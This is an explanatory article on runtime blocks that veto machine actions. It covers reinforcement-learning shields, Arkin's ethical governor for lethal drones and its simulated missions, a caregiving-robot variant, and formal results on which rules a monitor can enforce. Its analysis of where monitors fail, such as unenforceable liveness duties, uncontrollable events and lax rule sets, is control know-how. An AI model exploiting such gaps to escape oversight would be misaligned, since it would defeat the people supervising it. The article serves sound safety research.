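# Shields, normative supervisors and ethical governors as blocks on forbidden actions

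## How a runtime block works and the moral distinction at issue

A runtime block is a component that checks each action a machine proposes against a rule set of prohibitions and duties, just before the machine carries the action out. It can stop the action or replace it with another. Engineers keep the block separate from the part of the machine that pursues the task, so that the same prohibitions hold whether the machine is delivering parcels, driving a car or aiming a weapon.

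Several lines of research have produced such components. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor for armed robots, which suppresses or alters a lethal action unless the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit it. Researchers in formal verification developed shields, which they compute from a precise specification and a model of the machine's surroundings. Others have built a normative supervisor, a module that attaches a theorem prover for norms to a learning machine. Both the mathematics and the rules differ a good deal between designs.

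### Agents, rewards and policies

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. The agent is the robot or program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the robot's position on a map. The agent picks an action, such as moving one square south. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to that change. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions. The best policy gives the agent the most reward on average. To find it, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

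Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ are together worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

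*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies this to a delivery robot on a grid. The state is the robot's position, the actions are moves in four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, arriving on the tenth step gives a discounted reward of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and arriving on the twentieth gives about 0.83. This discounting is the robot's only incentive to arrive sooner, and the reward gives it no incentive to avoid knocking people over on the way.

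### Penalizing and blocking

One remedy is to add a moral term to the reward. Dargasz uses one that subtracts 1 when the robot pushes someone into the water and adds 1 when everyone has reached safety. But a policy that maximizes reward will still push someone if the reward gained exceeds the penalty. Suppose a person stands in the robot's way, and the robot can deliver the parcel on the tenth step by pushing past or on the twentieth by waiting. By the figures above, waiting reduces the robot's reward by about 0.09, so the policy would push if the penalty were 0.05 and wait if it were 1.

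Even a high penalty for a forbidden action does not ensure that an agent will avoid it. An agent that is still exploring will try the action to learn what the penalty is. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after exploration, when the agent takes the action it believes is best, there is no guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe one. Dargasz describes a partial solution by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, a method that finds the smallest weight on the moral reward at which every optimal policy also collects as much moral reward as possible. But this guarantee applies to the optimal policy, so the agent has it only once training has brought it close enough to the optimum.

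A runtime block makes a forbidden action unavailable instead of penalizing it, however much reward the action would bring, both during training and afterward. Designers can place the block at either of two points.

A block that acts before the agent chooses gives it a list of permitted actions, and the agent makes the final decision by picking the one it values most. Könighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding. It is easy to build with several standard learning algorithms, which come in versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. It can be hard to add to algorithms without such a version.

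In post-shielding, the block acts after the agent has proposed an action, and either lets the action through or replaces it. This works with almost any agent, because it changes only the agent's output, but it can interfere with learning. If a robot proposes to move south, the block makes it stand still, and the training procedure credits what follows to "move south", the robot learns something false about moving south. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise tying the reward to the action the robot performed. They also suggest that the replacement should resemble the original proposal, or that the agent should submit a ranked list from which the block takes the highest safe action.

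Neither position helps when the rules forbid everything the agent could do. No shield exists in that case, and the practical solution is to relax the requirement. Some designs default to a null response, such as holding fire or standing still. Their designers consider it harmless, but whether standing still is harmless depends on the situation.

### Safety and liveness

The theory of program verification divides requirements into two classes, and a requirement's class affects what a block can enforce. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in "the drone never hits a building". Any violation shows after finitely many steps, because once the drone has hit a building, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the drone eventually reaches its destination". No finite stretch of flight can violate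 that, because the drone might still arrive later.

A block can catch the step that would complete a violation of a safety property. A liveness property has no such step, so a veto can only rule out steps that would make the good outcome impossible. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery far from its destination, but something else has to make the drone go there.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation is clear by minute 31. The same applies to duties to help. Dargasz imagines people who have fallen into water and cannot climb out, but who will not drown. The robot's duty to pull them out at some point is a liveness property. If they will drown after a certain time, the duty to reach them before then is a safety property, because a failure can be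 detected after finitely many steps.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Moral philosophers draw a different distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose one man dies because somebody pushes his head under water, and another, who cannot swim, drowns because a bystander who could save him does not. Somebody could have prevented either death by behaving differently, but the person who pushed did harm, while the bystander allowed it. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) use this pair of cases to discuss how to draw the distinction in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They separate the distinction from what anyone intended. A driver who kills a pedestrian by accident has done harm, while someone who lets a child drown to inherit his fortune has allowed it.

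Many philosophers hold that doing harm, such as pushing someone into danger, is harder to justify than allowing it, such as failing to rescue them. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results alone, deny that the difference matters in itself.

An agent-relative constraint goes further and forbids each agent to do a certain thing itself, even when doing it once would prevent others from doing it more often. Under such a constraint, a person may not drown one victim even if that would stop two other people from each drowning someone. A rule that everyone must minimize the total number of such killings would permit the act and might require it.

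The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not match the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A ban on pushing is a safety property. A duty to rescue sounds like a liveness property, a demand that something good should happen, but a duty to reach the drowning swimmer in time is also a safety property. A designer can therefore write a rule against letting him die in the same form as a rule against killing him.

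### The bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all of these issues with a small grid world, a map of square fields on which everything moves one field at a time. Water separates a northern shore from a southern one, and one narrow bridge crosses it. A robot starts on the northern shore and has to bring a package to a field on the southern shore as fast as possible. It can move in four directions, stand idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent water field.

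People wander about the map, and sometimes one of them falls off the bridge by chance. If the robot enters a bridge field where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot helps.

Two facts matter morally: whether someone is on the bridge, and whether someone is in the water. They give four situations.

- Nobody is on the bridge or in the water, and the robot can get on with its delivery.
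- Someone is drowning and the bridge is clear. The robot ought to drop the delivery and go to the rescue.
- Someone is crossing the bridge and nobody is in the water. If the shortest route runs through that person, the robot ought to wait until the bridge is free.
- Someone is drowning, and a person on the bridge blocks the robot's way to the rescue. The robot can wait, and perhaps let the swimmer drown, or it can go ahead and push the second person in.

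The two duties conflict only when the robot's next step towards the rescue would also push someone off. If the robot can reach the swimmer without crossing the occupied field, it can respect both.

A block handles the third situation easily. It removes "south" from the list, and the robot idles or moves aside. The second situation is harder, because forbidding the robot to push people will not bring it to the swimmer. A block could remove every action except the step towards him, but a list with one entry amounts to an order, so it is questionable whether such a component is still vetoing anything.

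Dargasz writes both duties as constraints, each with a cost and a ceiling on how much cost may build up. A push adds 1 to the first cost, and a drowning adds 1 to the second. With both ceilings at 0, the rule set may forbid every action in the dilemma. Raising only the ceiling on drownings to 1 gives avoiding harm that the robot does priority over preventing harm that it doesn't cause. Both harms enter the mathematics in the same way, so the moral priority comes entirely from the person who sets the ceilings. Dargasz doubts that rescue belongs among the constraints and finds it more natural to say that the robot has to change its task from delivering a package to saving someone.

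The fourth situation resembles a case in Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). Rescuers are racing in a jeep to save five people from the tide, and they can reach them only by driving over a man who is stuck on the narrow road ahead and otherwise in no danger. Foot concludes that they may not drive over him. The bridge case is milder in that the person the robot pushes lands in the water alive and might still be pulled out, but harsher in that only one life may be at stake on the far side. Baum and colleagues leave open which choice is right and ask only that the robot have good reasons for its choice, though the ranking they use for illustration puts the rescue first.

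In 2024 the bridge scenario had been described but not implemented. Dargasz has since built it as a simulation, with up to three bridges and adjustable odds that a person falls in or that a collision pushes someone off. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) presents a later design that keeps a separate moral module to confine the agent to permissible actions.

Designers of runtime blocks disagree with one another and with their critics on three questions. The first is whether vetoing a machine's own actions matches the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. A robot that stands still at the bridge has pushed nobody, but someone may be drowning while it waits. The second is how much blocking reduces the robot's competence, both through deliveries that arrive late or never and through what the robot fails to learn because the block overruled it. The third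 is what anyone can prove about a machine with a block attached. A shield can guarantee that the robot never enters an occupied field of the modelled bridge, but this does not protect a person on the real bridge whom the robot's camera has failed to detect.

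## Arkin's ethical governor for lethal robots

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the ethical governor as a second check before an armed robot uses lethal force. One part of the robot finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor sits between that part and the weapons and checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement (orders on when and where a force may fire). Under this design, the robot can always hold fire, because a machine does not need to shoot to save itself.

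Arkin took the name "ethical governor" from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set limits. Communications of the ACM reports that he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000.

### The case for an armed robot with rules

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims only that robots could behave better in battle than human soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly. He cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

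Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers for several reasons. A robot can wait when a target is uncertain, because its survival matters less than a soldier's. It does not become angry or afraid, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not force new information to fit existing expectations, an error that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

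The survey shows that soldiers could improve a lot, but Arkin had no comparable measurements for robots. He lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the problems researchers still had to solve.

### What the governor checks

Arkin writes ρ for a response the robot might make and P for the set of all such responses. The rule set divides lethal responses into ethical and unethical ones. The governor passes an ethical lethal response on to the weapons and maps an unethical one onto the null response, ø:

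- G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P<sub>l-ethical</sub>
- G(ρ) = ø if ρ is in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allow the governor to substitute an ethically acceptable response. Whenever the governor intervenes, it reports to the robot's planning system and the human operator which rule the attack would have broken, so that they can make another plan.

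The governor stores each rule as a constraint, a record with these fields:

- the type, either a prohibition or an obligation
- the origin, such as the laws of war
- whether the rule is active on this mission
- a short and a full description for human readers
- a class, such as proportionality or discrimination, which only affects the order in which the governor applies the rules
- the logical form, which states when the rule applies.

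For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". It applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The laws of war stay in long-term memory across missions, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Each mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

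Before the governor can apply these rules, the perception system has to classify what the robot detects. It gives each object a class p, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and λ is only 0.90, the robot may not attack, but it can change its behavior to get better evidence. The rules use only true and false values, so once a target passes the threshold, a certainty of 0.96 has the same effect on them as one of 0.99.

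### From proposal to permission

The algorithm that Arkin's group published in 2009 runs in this order:

1. The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authorization to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, the robot may not attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and replans.
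4. It evaluates the obligations. If none of them requires lethal force, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
5. It looks for a proportionate way to attack, and suppresses the attack if there is none.

Writing F₁ to Fₘ for the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the active obligations, an attack passes steps 3 and 4 only if

(not F₁ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ).

A single prohibition is therefore enough to stop an attack, however many obligations call for it.

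The governor never starts an attack. It only judges attacks that another part of the robot has proposed, and an attack must be obligatory as well as permitted before the robot can fire. The word "obligation" is misleading because it suggests a rule that makes the robot fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call obligations "the sole justification for the use of lethal force" and say that permissibility alone is inadequate. They want commanders to state in advance exactly what the robot should attack, so that it is clear who is responsible when it does.

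These obligations also do not protect third parties. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is very different from the duty, in the bridge example, to pull a drowning person out of the water. If an armed robot sees gunmen about to shoot villagers and holds its fire, the governor does not intervene, because it can block the robot's own use of force but can't make it rescue anyone. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot might defend fellow soldiers under attack, but under this design it could use lethal force to do so only if an obligation called for attacking the people who threatened them.

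### Choosing a weapon

Even when the rules permit an attack, the robot might use too much force, so the governor searches for a weapon and a release point, the position from which to launch it. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For every release point that would work, it first checks the prohibitions again, since a bomb aimed at a lawful target might still hit a hospital. It then estimates "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. It keeps the release point with the least carnage.

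The governor then compares the expected collateral damage with the military necessity of the target, rated from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The prototype graded collateral damage as none, low, medium or high, and set a limit for each level of necessity:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the collateral damage would be too high, the governor evaluates a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it suppresses the attack. At level 5 the table permits any degree of collateral damage, so only the prohibitions still protect civilians.

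The prototype used a table of hypothetical figures. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, the choice of weapon greatly affected both the chance of destroying the convoy and the radius within which noncombatants could be harmed. A chain gun had a 2 percent chance and a radius of 1 foot. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and a radius of 20 feet. A GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, had a 90 percent chance and a radius of 2,000 feet, covering 10,000 times as much area as the missile.

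The order in which the governor evaluates weapons also matters, because it accepts the first one that has a permissible release point. It minimizes carnage among the release points for that weapon, but doesn't check whether a weaker weapon would do less harm. Against the convoy, it would evaluate the bomb first, and if the bomb's collateral damage came within the limit, it would never evaluate the missile.

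### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, its simulation software. A simulated drone flew along a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It had permission to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two kill zones, areas that the mission's orders designated for attack. The targets had a military necessity of 2. The researchers set the rest of the robot to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

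In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The robot identifies them and proposes an attack. The governor determines that they are in the kill zone but also close to a cultural landmark, because the prototype counts a cemetery as one. The prohibition on attacking cultural property therefore applies, and the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason, without going on to assess the target's value.

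In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor chooses the GBU-12 and looks for a release point. It rejects points from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects points from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm. It permits the attack once it finds a point that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

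The drone spared the hospital because no level of military necessity would have allowed it to bomb one. It spared the apartment building because of the table's limits at the current level of necessity, but at level 5 the table would not have protected the residents. The drone also had Hellfire missiles, which might have spared the taxi but would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. The algorithm did not weigh that trade-off because it had already approved the bomb.

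These demonstrations showed that the software worked as intended. The researchers chose the rules, the landmarks and the weapon figures, and the simulation supplied the targets, so the tests can't show how often such a robot would mistake a civilian for a soldier. Arkin told Weng in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017) that the system was a proof-of-concept prototype that his group never intended for use in the field.

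### Deaths the governor permits

The possible deaths in the taxi are consistent with the rules Arkin wanted the robot to follow. Under the principle of double effect, an attack that kills civilians can be excusable even if the attacker foresaw their deaths, as long as the attacker did not intend them and the harm is proportionate to the military gain. Arkin adopts a stricter version from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to intend to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible.

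The search for a release point is meant to carry out that second intention, but does so only partly because it stops at the first acceptable weapon. Even a search that considered every weapon would permit some foreseen deaths. If the bomb kills the people in the taxi, the robot has done harm, in moral philosophers' sense, rather than merely allowed it. The governor therefore blocks the robot from harming innocent people only when the harm is unlawful or excessive under its rule set.

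If an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, another component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot for the rest of the mission. It raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they say the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the robot loses its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, the robot loses all of its weapons until people have reviewed the mission.

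In one simulation, the robot predicted that a bomb would harm no civilians, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The adaptor calculated the guilt as

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. Each death added 1, exceeding the permitted level of casualties added 50, and exceeding the permitted level of damage to buildings added 25. The factor of 0.75 reflected the importance of the mission, and a more important one would have produced less guilt. So civilian deaths within the permitted level add very little. The death of a friendly soldier had infinite weight in the same formula. The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily and describe them as placeholders, but anyone who fielded such a system would have to choose real ones.

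### Identification and judgment

The governor depends on the robot distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume this, and that accurate identification was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" when they wrote. If the robot mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a soldier with a rifle, the governor will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. The cemetery scenario would also have ended differently if the robot had not recognized the cemetery, because the governor would not have applied the prohibition.

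Arkin replies that machines will eventually identify targets better than people do, with faster computers, more kinds of sensors and data from many viewpoints. Until then, he would restrict the robots to situations where mistakes are less likely. He told Weng that he meant narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in intense fighting between states. He would exclude counterinsurgency, where fighters often live among civilians. This restriction makes the design more plausible, but it excludes many of the wars in which soldiers find it hardest to avoid killing civilians.

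Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, thinks that better sensors would not be enough, because recognizing a civilian can require understanding what people are doing and why. He also argues that proportionality is a human judgment, because no common measure exists for weighing civilian lives against a military advantage. Arkin's governor leaves part of this judgment to people, who assign each target its military necessity. But the software still converts civilian deaths and damage to buildings into a level of collateral damage, then uses the governor's table to determine whether that level is acceptable. A person who, hours before the attack, rates a convoy's military necessity as 2 has not judged whether destroying it is worth the lives of the people in a particular taxi.

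### Who is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons even if they become good at identifying targets. He argues that someone must be responsible for a war crime, and that it would be unfair to blame the commander who sent a robot if the robot makes its own decisions. Peter Asaro also worries that responsibility would be lost. Andreas Matthias describes a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their operators can no longer predict what the machines will do.

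Arkin and colleagues answer with a responsibility advisor, software that makes people accept responsibility before a mission. The operator must confirm that they have had the right training. They must then read each obligation that authorizes lethal force on the mission, with an explanation of what it means and why it applies, and tick a box to accept it. The advisor also shows what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions. To reduce the gap that Matthias describes, the designers prevent the governor's rules from changing through learning during a mission, and they show operators any changes made between missions.

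People can also overrule the governor. Communications of the ACM describes one override that works like a big red button marked "don't shoot", and another that lets people order an attack the robot has refused. Before such an attack, the advisor explains the refusal and requires two people to approve. Military lawyers also receive a message so that they can review the attack afterward. Arkin and colleagues think that a human might justifiably set aside the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent, but that a robot never should.

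The advisor would make it easier to find out who authorized an attack and what they knew. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will be on record, but a weaker one to Sparrow, who asks whether blame would be fair. An operator who ticks a box next to "enemy convoys must be engaged" has accepted that rule, but may have had no way to foresee that the robot would mistake a line of buses for a convoy. Arkin and colleagues concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of this kind.

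### Whether the governor is ethical at all

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but the operator of an armed robot wants to destroy the enemy, which an effective governor will sometimes prevent. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible under Arkin's proposal.

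Matthias developed the point in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). The military writes its own rules of engagement in secret and would also control the robot's code. An impartial morality would sometimes favor the enemy, so he expects the military to install one that favors its own side. He would want independent people to write the moral software and the public to be able to inspect it.

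This is a serious problem for Arkin's design. The governor can stop a robot from breaking its rules, but it has no protection against people who write lax rules, set low thresholds for identifying targets or rate every target as a 5. The infinite weight on friendly deaths in the guilt formula, even if it is only a placeholder, shows how easily designers can build in partiality. But "impossible" goes too far. Armies have their own reasons to obey the laws of war, including the risk of war crimes charges and the effect of atrocities on their troops and on local people. A governor could also help a commander who wants to prevent crimes by their own forces.

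Matthias also complains that the rules of engagement can contradict each other. His example is the rules for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book on lethal robots. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying in enemy airspace. Matthias reads the second rule as covering civilian airliners. But the governor checks prohibitions first, so it would spare the airliner if the first rule were among its prohibitions and the robot recognized the plane as civilian. Contradictions of this kind would make the robot too cautious more often than too violent.

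Matthias's deeper objection is that Arkin treats morality as the correction of deviations from an approved action, when it also involves conscience and dissent. He also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) does describe the project as an artificial "conscience", and Arkin's group holds that a robot should refuse unethical orders. In the survey he ran for the project, 59 percent of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot should have the right to do so. But the robot can refuse only what its constraints forbid. It can't decide, as a soldier can, that a lawful order is wrong or that a law is unjust.

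Matthias is right that the machine is not a moral agent. That matters if "ethical" implies that it is one, but the machine does not need a conscience if the aim is to make a weapon follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. For that aim, "legal governor" would be a more accurate name.

### Law and military policy

In October 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, though the existing laws of war apply to them. Government experts have been working on elements of a possible agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference is due in November 2026. The experts work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In the United States, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the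 use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot or a weapon to include a component like Arkin's governor.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's military project ended around 2010, but he adapted the governor for medical care. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed one for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can weaken facial muscles, so patients look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may then misread them, and the relationship can suffer. The robot sits in on their sessions and intervenes when something threatens either person's dignity.

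The researchers replaced the military constraints with six if-then rules based on medical guidance. Four are prohibitions, which apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts or stays silent for too long. The other two are obligations that the patient stay until the session ends and that both people be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and intervenes if the patient later exceeds that average by a set margin for long enough. It might then turn its head to the patient and say, "Let's calm down now." If several rules apply at once, the safety rule takes priority.

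The medical version of the governor is hardly a runtime block anymore. It checks how people behave, whereas the military version checks what the robot proposes to do. The medical robot still does nothing by default, but it has to act when someone breaks a rule. The choice of rules also raises a question about whose dignity the robot protects, because all of them except the safety rule concern the patient's conduct, and none applies when a caregiver yells or swears at a patient.

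One occupational therapy expert reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's interventions should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised them. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes a later study in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of simulated sessions and gave their opinions of the robot's responses. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that his group had not yet tested the system with Parkinson's patients. As with the armed drone, the published evaluations cover how the robot responds in scenarios its designers prepared, not whether it improves care.

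## Runtime monitors that check each step against a rule set

Most runtime monitors need only a rule set about which actions may follow which, and a point in the system through which every action has to pass. At that point, the monitor compares the proposed action with a record of what has happened so far, then allows or blocks it. These monitors don't make predictions, whereas Arkin's governor estimates how much damage a weapon will do before approving an attack.

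Computer security has relied on runtime monitors for decades. A firewall is one, and so is the part of an operating system that checks whether a program may open a file. The main argument for this design is that the monitor can treat the program as a black box. It can stop a program from deleting a file whether the attempt results from a programming error, an attacker who has taken over the program or a language model that misunderstood a request.

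The rules a monitor can enforce depend on how it can intervene. Some monitors can only halt the program, some can also hold actions back and release them later, and some can start actions themselves.

### Halting the program

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that run alongside a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He expressed the rules as security automata, each with a set of states Q, one or more starting states Q₀, a set of inputs I and a transition function δ, which lists the states that can follow each combination of state and input. Each step the program is about to take is an input. If the automaton has a transition for that input from its current state, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

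One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so that it can't leak what it read. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to the state "file read", which has transitions for every step except sending a message. The monitor doesn't have to store the program's whole history, because the current state records everything the rule depends on.

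Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on what information the monitor has:

- It observes a single run of the program, so each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself. This excludes some rules about secrecy. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.
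- It has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program even if later steps could repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking them.
- It has to act after finitely many steps, so it can't enforce a rule that only an endless run can break.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can enforce the rule that the seller may then do nothing except provide the service. But the seller can comply by doing nothing. The monitor can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because that is a liveness property.

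Halting a program more often than necessary never breaks a safety property. This makes monitors easy to combine, since a program that runs under several at once obeys all their rules. It also means that a monitor can enforce any safety property that doing nothing satisfies by blocking every action, so a useful monitor must do more than enforce the rules. Researchers therefore want a monitor to be sound, meaning that it ensures every run obeys the rules, and transparent, meaning that it does not change runs that would have obeyed them anyway.

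Terminating a program can be dangerous if the program is flying a drone. Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program when a step is refused, so that it can choose a different one. He found that this option would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. It does make monitors more practical, and most recent designs for language-model agents use it.

### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton. It can suppress an action while the program carries on as if the action had happened, and it can insert actions on the program's behalf. Together, these powers let it hold back a series of actions until the series is complete and obeys the rules, then carry them all out, similar to how databases handle transactions.

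Suppose a rule requires a ledger entry for every payment. A run that stops after a payment breaks the rule, but the same run would satisfy it if the program went on to make the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to stop every payment, in case the program crashed before making the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program makes the entry and then carry out both.

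Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce rules called infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing satisfies the rule and a computer can check whether a finite run complies. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it complies at infinitely many points. For example, a program that keeps completing its payments and ledger entries keeps returning to compliance. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

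The edit automaton enforces the audit through a kind of veto, although it seems to show that a monitor can make good things happen. It holds back everything the program does until the program performs an audit. If the program never does, none of its actions takes effect, and the result complies because nothing has happened.

A monitor that holds back actions still cannot enforce some liveness properties. For example, a rule might require a program to close every resource it opens, such as a file. With two or more resources, the program can always open one before closing another. It may eventually close each of them without ever having all of them closed at once, so the monitor may never be able to safely release the actions it has held back.

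Holding actions back also requires the program to continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come. It also cannot safely postpone an action whose effect depends on its timing. The problem is worse for robots, because a robot can't treat a bridge as crossed and then plan its next move from the other side. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability to buffer actions unrealistic and notes that later research dropped it.

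### Events a monitor cannot stop

Schneider also noticed that a monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting the program. Suppose a rule forbids a system to deny anyone a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. The time limit makes this a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule limits the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

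*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this observation into the theory by distinguishing controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from only-observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. A failure usually is too, since a monitor that could prevent failures would not need rules about what to do after one.

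They then proved exactly which rules a monitor can enforce by halting a program. The main condition is that every violation must result from a controllable action. More precisely, every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into compliance and that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe. The rule must also permit the empty run, in which nothing has happened, and a computer must be able to decide whether a finite run is the beginning of a compliant one.

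Suppose a records system has two rules, "never delete a record without approval" and "report a breach within a day". The monitor can stop the system from deleting a record or sending a report, so those actions are controllable. Approvals, breaches and the ticks of an hourly clock are only observable.

A monitor can enforce the rule that a record may be deleted only after a manager approves the deletion. For each record, the monitor starts in the state "not approved" and moves to "approved" when a manager approves. If the system tries to delete a record in the state "not approved", the monitor stops it. The monitor can't control whether the manager approves, but it can still enforce the rule because only a deletion can break it.

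The monitor cannot enforce the rule about breaches in this way, because it works by vetoing forbidden actions and the system breaks this rule by failing to act. Suppose the system detects a breach at noon on Monday. At the deadline, noon on Tuesday, it has not yet broken the rule, because it could still send the report. It breaks the rule as soon as the deadline passes, which the monitor can't prevent. Halting the system earlier would only ensure that it never sent the report.

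Basin and colleagues likewise note that a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three units of time after a failure, but not a duty to deliver something within three units of a request.

This result limits what designers gain by adding deadlines to duties. In the bridge example, the duty to rescue a swimmer before a deadline is a safety property, but a block that only vetoes the robot's actions can't enforce it. The swimmer drowns as time passes, and there may be no action the block could have vetoed to prevent it.

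It can be hard to see whether a rule depends on an event outside the monitor's control. In another example from Basin and colleagues, a program must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure, before it does anything else. The monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure might occur while the program is still undoing its actions.

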